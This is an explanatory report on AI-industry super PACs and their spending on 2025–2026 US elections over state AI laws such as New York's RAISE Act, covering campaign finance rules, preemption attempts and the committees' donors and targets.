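# AI Super PACs and Electoral Spending on AI Regulation in the United States, 2025–2026

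## How super PACs work and why AI investors formed them

Between August 2025 and November 2026, investors, executives and companies in the AI industry paid for election advertising in dozens of American races. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend without limit as long as they do not contribute to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. The races were in the 2026 party primaries and the midterms of 3 November, when voters chose all 435 members of the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate.

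The spending reflects a disagreement over who should write the rules for AI. Congress has passed no general AI law, but several states, including New York and California, have passed their own. Leading the Future, a super PAC network financed mainly by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants a single national approach. Public First, a rival network whose non-profit arm has received $20 million from the AI company Anthropic, backs candidates who favour stricter rules. By mid-June 2026, AI-focused super PACs had spent $43.3 million on congressional races, according to a count by the non-profit OpenSecrets cited in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

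That is a small sum nationally. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) cites a projection by the ad-tracking firm AdImpact of $11.6 billion in political advertising for the whole cycle. Tens of millions of dollars could still matter because American law lets a donor concentrate spending, and in some American elections concentrated spending can have a large effect.

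### The two rulings of 2010

In the 2025–26 cycle, an individual may give a House or Senate candidate $3,500 per election, and a corporation may give nothing. Before 2010, a corporation also could not use its own funds for advertising that urged people to vote for or against a federal candidate. The Supreme Court removed the advertising ban on 21 January 2010 in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, a case about a non-profit's film criticizing Hillary Clinton. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers campaign finance law.

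The Court's argument depended on what counts as corruption. It had long accepted limits on gifts to candidates because a donor can give money in exchange for a promise. Spending that the candidate does not control is less useful for making such a deal, so the Court concluded that independent expenditures "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption" (quoted in FEC, 2010). The justices left the ban on corporate gifts to candidates in place. They also upheld the disclosure rules, reasoning that having to report spending does not prevent anyone from speaking.

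*Citizens United* let corporations and unions spend unlimited sums on independent election advocacy, but it did not settle whether people could pool unlimited sums in a committee to do the same. Federal law then capped gifts to such a committee at $5,000 a year. SpeechNow, a group of individuals who wanted to pool their money this way, had asked the FEC in November 2007 whether the cap applied to them. The commission had only two members at the time and needed four votes to answer, so the group sued. On 26 March 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the cap could not apply to SpeechNow. It reasoned from *Citizens United* that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can gifts to a group that only spends independently. The ruling concerned gifts from individuals, and the FEC extended the same treatment to corporations and unions a few months later. The resulting committees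 are formally called "independent expenditure-only committees" and are commonly known as super PACs.

The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that the groups are truly independent. The trial judge in the SpeechNow case doubted it. According to the FEC, the judge looked at groups that spent millions in 2004 while keeping close ties to the parties, and called such nominally independent groups "uniquely positioned to serve as conduits for corruption". The appeals court rejected that view, but the doubt has persisted, which is why the rules against coordination now matter so much.

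### What counts as coordination

An advertisement that a super PAC coordinates with a candidate counts as a contribution to that candidate, which a super PAC may not make. The FEC's *Coordinated communications* sets out a three-part test, and an advertisement must meet all three parts to count as coordinated. First, somebody other than the campaign must pay for it. Second, its content must be electoral. For example, it might call for a vote, republish campaign material, or name a House or Senate candidate in that candidate's district or state within 90 days of an election. Third, the payer and the campaign must have dealt with each other in one of several listed ways. The campaign might have requested or agreed to the advertisement, been involved in decisions about its audience or timing, or discussed its own plans with the payer in a way that shaped the advertisement. An advertisement also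 meets this part if a shared vendor or recent former employee passes inside information from the campaign to the payer. No formal agreement is necessary.

The rules against coordination between super PACs and campaigns have broad exceptions. Using information from a public source does not count as coordination, so campaigns post their preferred messages and stock footage on open web pages for friendly committees to use. A consulting firm may work for both a campaign and a super PAC supporting it if a written policy keeps the two teams apart. The rules rarely affect attack ads, because a committee can try to defeat a candidate without speaking to any campaign. This matters for the AI money because its best-known use was an attack.

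### What the public learns, and when

Up to the 20th day before an election, a group that spends $10,000 or more on a race must report it to the FEC within 48 hours. After that day, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. Under the rules in the FEC's *24-hour reports*, the filer certifies, under penalty of perjury, that the spending was independent.

Super PACs disclose their donors only in periodic reports, so the names can appear long after the money is given. According to the FEC's *Supplemental filing information for PACs and parties (2026)*, super PACs can file monthly or quarterly, and quarterly filers add a report before any election in which they have unreported activity. Under the dates in the FEC's *2026 Monthly reports*, a monthly filer had to report gifts made up to 31 May by 20 June, three days before New York's 23 June primary, and gifts made in June by 20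 July. The last report before the general election covered activity only to 14 October, so a donor who gave on 15 October, or who funded a committee formed that week, did not have to be named until 3 December, a month after the election. This delay helps explain the appeal of "pop-up" super PACs, which CBS News has reported form and spend late in a race.

Some donors never appear. A 501(c)(4) group, which takes its name from a section of the tax code, is a non-profit that may take part in politics so long as politics is not its main purpose, and it need not publish a list of donors. What it must reveal depends on how it spends:

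- If it buys advertisements that call for a vote for or against a candidate, it must name everyone who gave it more than $200 in the year to influence elections. The FEC had a narrower rule, under which a group named only donors who had paid for the particular advertisement. A court struck that rule down in 2018 and an appeals court agreed two years later, as the FEC's *Appeals court affirms invalidation of disclosure rule in Crossroads GPS v. CREW* (2020) records.
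- If it runs issue advertising, which praises or attacks a politician's position and stops short of mentioning the vote, it usually reports nothing. The exception is broadcast, cable and satellite advertising that names a candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election.
- If it gives the money to a super PAC, the super PAC's report names the non-profit, and the people behind the non-profit stay off it. The explanation of this step in USAFacts' *Dark money definition* is about as simple as the manoeuvre itself.

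Non-profits and shell companies with undisclosed funders gave super PACs $1.3 billion in the 2024 cycle, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that wants fuller disclosure. That was most of the untraceable spending on federal races, which *Dark Money Strategies Evolve to Keep Funders Hidden* (Petry, 2026), written for the same institute, put at $1.9 billion or more. The Campaign Legal Center, which litigates for stricter enforcement, cites a committee that registered in June 2024, promptly spent $7 million against the presidential candidate Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and drew most of its money from a single 501(c)(4). Both AI networks have non-profits of this kind, Build American AI on Leading the Future's side and Public First Action on the other. Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action is public because Anthropic announced it.

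The Federal Election Commission (FEC) lacked a quorum throughout the AI campaign. It needs four of its six commissioners to open an investigation, fine anyone or issue guidance, and by the end of April 2025 it had only three. CBS News found that the FEC resolved no enforcement cases between then and October 2026. In the twelve months before it lost its quorum, it had closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties. Its backlog doubled in a year to 307 cases. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that a Senate committee sent two nominees to the full chamber on 1 December 2026. Campaign finance law stayed in force, and the Justice Department could still bring criminal cases, according to Garrett (2025) of the Congressional Research Service. FEC staff also kept publishing reports, so the totals that committees filed are public, but nobody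 has tested the committees' claims of independence. Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer who now runs the Campaign Legal Center, told CBS News that the commission rarely acts fast on complaints even at full strength, but that the lapse added a sense that anything goes.

### Why a primary in a safe seat is the cheapest target

American parties choose their candidates through primaries, public elections that many states restrict to a party's registered voters. Independent raters usually treat fewer than one House seat in five as competitive. In the rest, one party's nominee is almost certain to win in November, so the dominant party's primary effectively decides who takes the seat.

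Few people vote in a congressional primary, while a contested general election draws several times as many. New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, has more than 700,000 residents, but only about 90,000 voted in the August 2022 Democratic primary that effectively decided who would represent it. When a seat is open and the field is crowded, a candidate can win with about a third of the vote. At that turnout, a third is about 30,000 people, and moving two or three thousand of them from one candidate to another can change who goes to Congress.

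General-election voters are also harder to sway, because most vote for their party regardless of advertising. In a primary, every candidate belongs to the same party, often with similar positions and little name recognition, so an advertisement may be the only thing a voter knows about them. In a contested general election, the national parties and their allied committees already spend millions, so an extra million adds little. The parties mostly stay out of safe-seat primaries, where an outside group with a few million dollars can outspend every candidate, even though broadcasters must offer candidates their lowest rates near an election and may charge a super PAC more.

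Spending on a safe-seat primary has a lasting effect because the winner tends to keep the seat for years. It is also a warning to incumbents in other safe seats, who face more risk from a well-funded challenger in their own party than from the opposing party.

The method is still not reliable. In a crowded field where candidates struggle for attention, attack ads also make their target better known. Television is a poor bargain in New York because a broadcast there reaches some twenty million people, nearly all of them outside any one district. "Cheapest" means the lowest cost per seat that might change hands, and there is a good chance the seat won't.

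### The RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, brought AI money to Manhattan. Alex Bores sponsored it in the New York State Assembly. The version both houses of the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

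Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the RAISE Act for six months. In the memorandum accompanying her signature on 19 December 2025, she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed because legislative leaders had agreed to change it through a chapter amendment, a New York custom in which the governor signs a bill as passed and the legislature then enacts the agreed changes as a second bill. The changes replaced a threshold based on the cost of computing with one based on revenue, cut the penalties, and created an oversight office, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes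 the negotiation as one between the governor and the bill's sponsors. Hochul signed the second bill on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The fullest account of the final text comes from the law firm Davis Polk (2026). It applies to developers of "frontier models", those that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must:

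- publish a framework that explains how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they do about it, and then follow that framework;
- send the state's Department of Financial Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks they find from using their own models internally;
- file a statement of ownership and pay a share of the cost of oversight.

The act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Private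 citizens cannot sue under the act.

Most of these requirements already applied in California, whose governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The two laws have the same computing and revenue thresholds and require nearly the same frameworks. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and adds ownership filings and fees, but it lacks California's whistleblower protections. The additional burden in New York looks modest for a company that already complies in California, so compliance costs alone seem unlikely to explain millions of dollars of advertising against one state legislator. However, the campaign against Bores began in November 2025, when the stricter June text was still on the governor's desk. The industry was more worried that other states would pass similar laws.

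### The attempts to override state laws in 2025

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Supporters of preemption for AI argued that companies could not follow fifty sets of rules. Opponents replied that Congress had no rules to replace the state laws, so preemption would mean no rules at all.

The first attempt to block state AI laws was part of the Republicans' large budget bill. The version the House passed in May 2025 barred states from enforcing laws on AI for ten years. To satisfy the rules for budget bills, supporters in the Senate made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money. Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a five-year version with exceptions, but Blackburn withdrew a few days later. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was smaller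 than the margin suggests, since many who had supported the idea voted to remove it once it had plainly lost. But the vote did show that hardly any senator would publicly defend a moratorium without conditions.

In November, House Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which attracts measures that cannot pass alone because Congress passes it every year. President Trump called for it. Members of both parties and many state officials objected, and the text released in early December left it out.

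Trump then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, issued on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order's stated aim was a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order binds federal agencies but cannot repeal a state statute, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center pointed out within days. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

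At the end of 2025, states were still legislating on AI. The White House sided with AI investors and could sue states and withhold grants, but it could not make law. Only Congress could give investors lasting preemption, and they needed support from both parties because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and neither party has that many. Technology companies were already lobbying heavily. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on it in 2025, according to a count by the campaign-finance reform group Issue One, cited by Michigan Public. But lobbying can only influence legislators already in office. Leading the Future began in August 2025, within two months of the Senate vote. Its founders could have had the idea earlier, so the timing proves little, but the defeat had shown them that they lacked enough support in Congress.

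| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Leading the Future launches |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| October 2025 | Alex Bores enters the race for New York's 12th district |
| November 2025 | Public First launches |
| Early December 2025 | Congress leaves preemption out of the defence bill |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365 |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act |
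| February 2026 | Anthropic announces its gift to Public First Action |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act's amendments |
| June 2026 | Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC against industry-backed candidates, launches |
| 23 June 2026 | New York holds its congressional primaries |
| 3 November 2026 | Midterm elections |

### The model: Fairshake in 2024

The AI donors had a recent precedent in Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) compares the two efforts, which shared people as well as methods. Andreessen Horowitz was a major donor to both Fairshake and the AI super PAC Leading the Future, and Josh Vlasto, a Fairshake spokesman, became one of Leading the Future's two leaders.

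Crypto companies were in trouble with regulators in the early 2020s and wanted Congress to write lenient rules for them. The super PAC Fairshake, funded mostly by Andreessen Horowitz and the crypto firms Coinbase and Ripple, spent about $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections. It supported industry-friendly candidates in both parties so that the industry would not depend on which party won. It had a sister committee for each party, Protect Progress for Democrats and Defend American Jobs for Republicans. The network spent about $10 million supporting each of two Democrats in close Senate races, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona.

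Fairshake punished only a few candidates, but it did so conspicuously. Early in 2024 it spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a California Democrat and critic of the crypto industry who was running for the Senate. She came third in the primary. That autumn the network spent about $40 million in Ohio to support Bernie Moreno, who defeated Sherrod Brown, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. The ads in these races had almost nothing to do with cryptocurrency. Those against Porter attacked her over campaign donations from other industries. Few voters cared about crypto regulation, so the committee used whatever subject seemed likely to work.

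The effect of Fairshake's spending is less certain than the industry's admirers claimed. Its candidates won the great majority of its races, but any committee that backs likely winners in safe seats will have a record like that. Porter had trailed in the polls before the advertisements began, and Brown was defending a seat in a state that Trump carried by 11 points, so both may well have lost anyway. Whether the money caused their defeats may not have mattered much for deterring other legislators, because a senator deciding how to vote on a crypto bill only had to know that opposing the industry might bring $40 million into the next race. In July 2025 Congress passed the industry's first major bill, on stablecoins, with substantial Democratic support. The vote is weak evidence that the spending worked, because Trump's return to office had also changed the politics of crypto by then.

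Molly White, an independent researcher who criticises the technology industry, expected the AI committees to work in the same way. She told NPR that one junior member of Congress would make little difference to regulation, but that the winning side would use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates".

The crypto industry's method of campaigning on other issues was not certain to work for AI. Unlike crypto, AI was a subject many voters had views about by 2026, and they worried about jobs and electricity bills. A super PAC that avoided the subject could not be sure its opponents would do the same. Leading the Future did not always avoid it either. One of its network's early advertisements against Bores attacked the RAISE Act itself as the kind of law that would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules".

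## The case for spending against state AI laws

Leading the Future objected to a "patchwork" of state rules before it campaigned against Bores. When the group launched in August 2025, its two strategists, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, told reporters that their opponents wanted to "erect a patchwork of regulation" and called their own network "the counterforce" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for Republican campaigns. Vlasto had been press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York. The group paired them because it wanted allies in both parties.

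### One product, fifty rulebooks

A company that trains a large AI model normally releases the same model everywhere and cannot easily sell a different version in each state, so if New York requires a change, users in Texas get it too. The strictest state then sets the rules for the whole country, although nobody outside that state elected its legislators. If several states impose different requirements, the company has to satisfy all of them. State legislators introduced well over a thousand AI bills in 2025, according to The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026). Most never pass, but companies still have to track them.

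Fixed compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. A large company can spread the salaries of fifty compliance lawyers over billions of dollars in revenue, but a startup with ten employees cannot. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups, calls them "Little Tech" and has argued since 2024 that badly designed regulation protects their larger competitors. The firm has a financial interest in this argument, but the economics is sound.

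The argument applies better to some laws than to others. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so those duties would affect hardly any startups. The argument is stronger against laws like the one Colorado passed in 2024, which set duties for businesses that use AI in decisions such as hiring and lending.

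The industry also argues that AI is interstate commerce, which the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate. A developer in California may train a model in a Texas data centre and sell access to a hospital in Ohio. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, Trump's executive order of December 2025 also objected to a patchwork of state laws because of its effects on interstate commerce, along with compliance costs and slower innovation.

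This is a good reason for Congress to legislate, but a weaker reason to think that states are barred from legislating in the meantime. Courts do strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state companies, or that burden commerce far more than they benefit the state. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law banning the sale of pork from pigs kept in small pens, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. AI companies could not count on judges to strike down state AI laws, so they needed votes in Congress.

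### China and the right to spend

In its launch announcement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), Leading the Future promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The reasoning is that the country with the best AI will gain military and economic power, and that Chinese developers are close enough behind for any American delay to matter. Moffatt and Vlasto later warned legislators against letting "demagoguery" distract them from the competition with China.

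The announcement did not estimate how much time American developers would lose to state laws. The current laws in New York and California mostly require companies to publish documents and report incidents, which takes staff time but should rarely delay a model. Under the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, however, a dispute over whether a model posed an unreasonable risk could have delayed its release for months. The China argument was therefore stronger against the bill Bores first wrote than against the law Hochul signed.

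Supporters also defended the spending as ordinary politics. The Next Web summarised their view that it was legal, partly disclosed and no different from what other industries do. Labour unions spend heavily on candidates who favour stronger labour laws, and the League of Conservation Voters campaigns against legislators with poor environmental records. The 2010 court rulings protect all of them equally. If people who want strict AI rules may organise to elect allies, investors who expect those rules to cost them money may do the same. Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, announced in December 2023 that the firm would back candidates of either party based only on their attitude to technology.

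The donors deny that they oppose regulation in general. Greg Brockman wrote on X in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation". Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported the remark alongside his donations.

The comparison with unions is legally sound but less convincing as a description of who is speaking. A union's political money comes from many members, while four people supplied nearly all the money that Leading the Future reported raising in 2025.

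### The committees

Leading the Future is a super PAC that mostly passes money to other committees. By early November 2026 it had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million each to Think Big and American Mission, according to Koltai (2026), *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Think Big advertises to Democrats and American Mission to Republicans.

Keeping Think Big and American Mission separate let the same donors send opposite messages. Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, found a Think Big advertisement praising Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA". An American Mission advertisement in Texas called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Neither advertisement mentioned AI, and a voter who saw one would have had no reason to connect it with the other or with AI investors.

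The network's non-profit arm, Build American AI, promotes legislation. In October 2025, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described its plans for a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation. The non-profit wanted a "uniform national approach", according to Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations*. It does not have to name its donors, although Leading the Future's filings show a $5 million gift to the non-profit in 2025.

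According to doc.surf, a Wikipedia mirror relaying a Wired investigation, Build American AI also paid TikTok and Instagram influencers $5,000 a video to present Chinese AI as a "national security threat". The influencers worked from scripts.

The network also works in the states. Its launch announcement named New York, California, Illinois and Ohio as the first states where it would operate, and in early 2026 it sent $3 million to a Florida committee, American Mission Florida.

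Another super PAC, Building the Future, appeared in the last weeks before the general election. Its ties to the network are less formal, but in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler call it "closely linked" to Leading the Future. It joined American Mission in supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina whose seat had looked safe until late in the race. Together, the two committees spent $4.8 million on her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

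### Money promised, raised and spent

Press coverage often described Leading the Future as a group with $100 million, $125 million or $140 million, figures that all came from the group itself. At launch it claimed "more than $100 million in initial funding already committed", though donors may not yet have paid what they committed. In January 2026 it announced that the whole network, including its non-profits, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and still had $70 million. In April it put the total at more than $140 million.

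The FEC filings show much lower totals. The news outlet NOTUS found that Leading the Future reported raising $50.3 million in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) put the figure at $50.8 million and the network's combined cash at $49.6 million.

Part of the gap may be money that went directly to the non-profits, which do not report their donors to the FEC, but that seems unlikely to explain all of it. If the network had raised $125 million and had $70 million left, it would have spent $55 million in about five months while entering only two congressional races. The announced totals probably included pledges. Reuters, citing the New York Times, reported that Brockman and his wife Anna later withdrew from a pledge of another $25 million, which gives this reading some support.

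The named donors are few. Greg Brockman, Anna Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025. In the first three months of 2026, Leading the Future raised another $25 million, all of it from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, and a company owned by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, gave $250,000 to American Mission. The AI search company Perplexity was also an announced backer.

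By October, Reuters had counted $75 million in donations, with $25 million from the Brockmans and $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Koltai attributes a figure of $125 million to FEC filings, but that matches the group's announcement, not the donations Reuters found. The end-of-campaign figures also point to about $75 million. The network had spent at least $54 million, according to a Bloomberg story republished by NDTV Profit as *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. It finished with just over $20 million, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

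| What the figure counts | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Committed at launch, August 2025 | Over $100 million | Leading the Future |
| Announced as raised in 2025, including non-profits | $125 million | Leading the Future |
| Reported to the FEC for 2025 | $50.3 million to $50.8 million | NOTUS, Bloomberg Law |
| Announced as raised by April 2026 | Over $140 million | Leading the Future |
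| Given by the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders by October 2026 | $75 million | Reuters |
| Spent on primaries | $27.4 million | UA.News |
| Spent on the general election | About $10 million | Stan |
| Spent in all | At least $54 million | NDTV Profit |
| Left after the election | Just over $20 million | Stan |

The primary and general election figures add up to less than the total. Part of the difference is money the network moved outside federal races, to groups such as Build American AI and the Florida committee.

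### Choosing candidates

In April 2026 Moffatt and Vlasto said they would judge candidates on "their commitment to advancing a national regulatory framework on AI". In practice this seems to have meant being willing to override state laws, or at least disliking regulation in general. Andy Barr, whom the group supported for the Senate in Kentucky, had told a newspaper that he wanted federal law to stop states from regulating AI. Julia Letlow, a Senate candidate in Louisiana, and Amanda McKinney, a House candidate in Washington state, said on their websites that they opposed "heavy-handed" rules. Gober promised on his website to protect American innovation from Chinese espionage and to support investment in AI infrastructure. Bloomberg reported that many of the other candidates had little record on AI.

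In April the group endorsed several sitting Democrats, including Representative Yvette Clarke of New York, who has sponsored federal bills that would make companies assess their algorithms for harm. Its endorsement of Clarke suggests that the group could accept a legislator who wanted federal rules, provided she was open to a single national standard. The Tech Oversight Project's *COALITION LETTER* (2026), which 13 other organisations joined, urged Clarke and four of the other endorsed Democrats, Representatives Gottheimer, Gomez, Liccardo and Subramanyam, to disavow the endorsement.

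The network was more consistent in the races it chose than in the views of the candidates it backed. It looked for safe seats where several candidates were competing for the nomination. In the Texas primaries it spent $1.4 million on four Republicans, all of whom won or reached a runoff, according to Fox News. It spent more than $1 million on Melissa Bean, a Democrat in Illinois running against candidates to her left, and a six-figure sum on Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina.

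After those wins it pledged $1.5 million to three more Republicans, in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. Trump had already endorsed the Montana and Iowa candidates, so they already had a large advantage. The money was more likely to matter in the race for Georgia's open seat, where he had not endorsed anyone. By the end of June the network had backed 28 candidates and run its one prominent attack campaign, against Bores, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

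### Early friends and a blocking minority

Leading the Future concentrated on primaries because it thought money there did more to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI policy, according to the UA.News summary of a TechCrunch report. Many first-time candidates for Congress have never had to take a position on AI. A group that helps one of them win a nomination gets to make its case before the candidate has settled on a position, and in a safe seat the relationship may last many years. The Texas spending was about $350,000 per candidate, less than a tenth of what the network and its ally later spent on Graham alone.

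A less flattering explanation for the preference for safe seats is that it rewards friends and produces an impressive record of wins. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the crypto industry's committees as following a "back the winners" strategy, spreading small sums over races their candidates were going to win anyway. Both explanations can be true, because a member of Congress who would have won without help may still remember who offered it.

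Leading the Future and its rival Public First put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general election races, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Campaign-finance specialists told Sledge that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become. In a close race, a committee also risks making an enemy of the winner. Leading the Future's main exception was the Senate, where it announced $2 million in September for Republican candidates in Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and South Dakota, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Those four states normally elect Republicans by wide margins.

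Senate procedure makes a modest number of allies valuable. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so 41 allies could block a future federal bill that the industry considered ruinous, even if a majority supported it. Winning 41 allies is easier than winning a majority, and because senators serve six-year terms, an ally elected in 2026 could cast a blocking vote until January 2033.

Blocking federal bills achieves only part of what Leading the Future wants, however. If Congress passes nothing, the RAISE Act and SB 53 stay in force, and other states can add their own laws. Preemption requires a federal law, which needs 60 votes in the Senate. A blocking minority can help win it only by bargaining. Its members would have to refuse to vote for any federal AI law that leaves state laws standing, so that senators who want child-safety or transparency rules must accept preemption to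 get them.

Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, described a similar approach when he told CNBC that overriding state laws was "going to be the foundation of anything we do". By July 2026 the White House had tried and failed to trade preemption for federal online-safety rules. Delay also hurt the industry, because every legislative session could produce more state laws. Vlasto may have had this in mind when he told CNBC that Congress needed to act "now and urgently".

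### Meta and Innovation Council Action

Meta spent its money on state politics. In August 2025 it confirmed plans for a California super PAC, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, and Particle News reported that it planned to contribute tens of millions of dollars. In September Meta started a second committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, for state races elsewhere, and hired consultants from both parties to run it.

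Leading the Future wants Congress to take AI regulation away from the states, whereas Meta was trying to influence the people who would write the state laws. The two efforts complement each other. Meta would have less need of friendly legislators in Sacramento if Congress overrode state AI laws, but they would be its main protection against the next California bill if Congress did nothing. Meta also has interests that the AI investors mostly do not share. State legislators regulate social media, especially children's use of it, so a friendly legislature would be useful to Meta even if Congress took over AI regulation completely.

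Innovation Council Action was closer to the White House than Leading the Future was. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, backed the group, which pledged to spend around $100 million. The Next Web reported that its donors included the crypto investors Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss and people around Elon Musk's company xAI. It registered as a 501(c)(4), so its pledge is harder to check than Leading the Future's.

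Innovation Council Action planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help and whom to oppose. It had few policy disagreements with Leading the Future, which intended from the start to follow Sacks's line on regulation, according to Fortune (2025). The two groups differed on party loyalty, because a Democrat who favoured a single national standard could win Leading the Future's support and still score badly on support for the president. Preemption needs Democratic votes in the Senate, so a campaign that punished Democrats for opposing Trump could make it harder for Leading the Future to get preemption passed.

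### What would replace the state laws

Critics of the industry's campaign often accept that one set of rules would be simpler than fifty, but they object that the proposals have tended to remove state laws and put little in their place. The moratorium the Senate rejected in July 2025 would have blocked state enforcement without creating federal rules for AI developers. NOTUS called the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. The Tech Oversight Project argued that preemption would wipe out existing state protections for children and teenagers.

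The White House's March 2026 proposal partly answers this objection. It asked Congress to act in seven areas, including child protection, free speech and the effects of data centres on communities. States would keep specified powers over child protection, zoning, procurement and public services, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*.

The RAISE Act and SB 53 deal with the risk of catastrophe from the most capable models, but the proposal addressed that risk only as a matter of national security. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports preemption in principle, welcomed the proposal as a major step forward but pointed out that it contained no transparency or safety-testing requirements for frontier developers and no protection for whistleblowers. A law based on the proposal could cancel the two states' safety rules without imposing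 equivalent federal duties on the companies. Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, told CNBC that there was "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing".

Leading the Future replies that it does want federal rules. Vlasto told CNBC that the group favours a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI". He denied that it was against state laws, citing its support for the final RAISE Act. Jesse Hunt, its spokesman, told Reuters that it was looking for people who would advance "a strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework". Andreessen Horowitz has been more specific. Its December 2025 roadmap for federal legislation called for penalties on harmful uses of AI, protections for children and a national requirement that developers publish basic information about their models.

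The RAISE Act is the most useful part of this reply because its contents are known. If Leading the Future accepts the act's requirements to publish safety frameworks and report incidents in New York, it has no obvious reason to reject them in a federal law, where companies would have to comply only once. Accepting them there would bring its position close to that of its rivals. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if there were a comprehensive federal approach.

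The group's campaigning gives less reason for confidence. It came to support the RAISE Act after Hochul secured weaker reporting requirements and lower penalties, but it still spent about $8 million against the law's sponsor. The candidates whose views Reuters described wanted to block state laws or avoid heavy-handed ones, and Reuters did not mention any of them supporting a federal safety duty. Build American AI used social media advertisements to ask Congress for a national standard in place of state rules, a request that concerns who should regulate.

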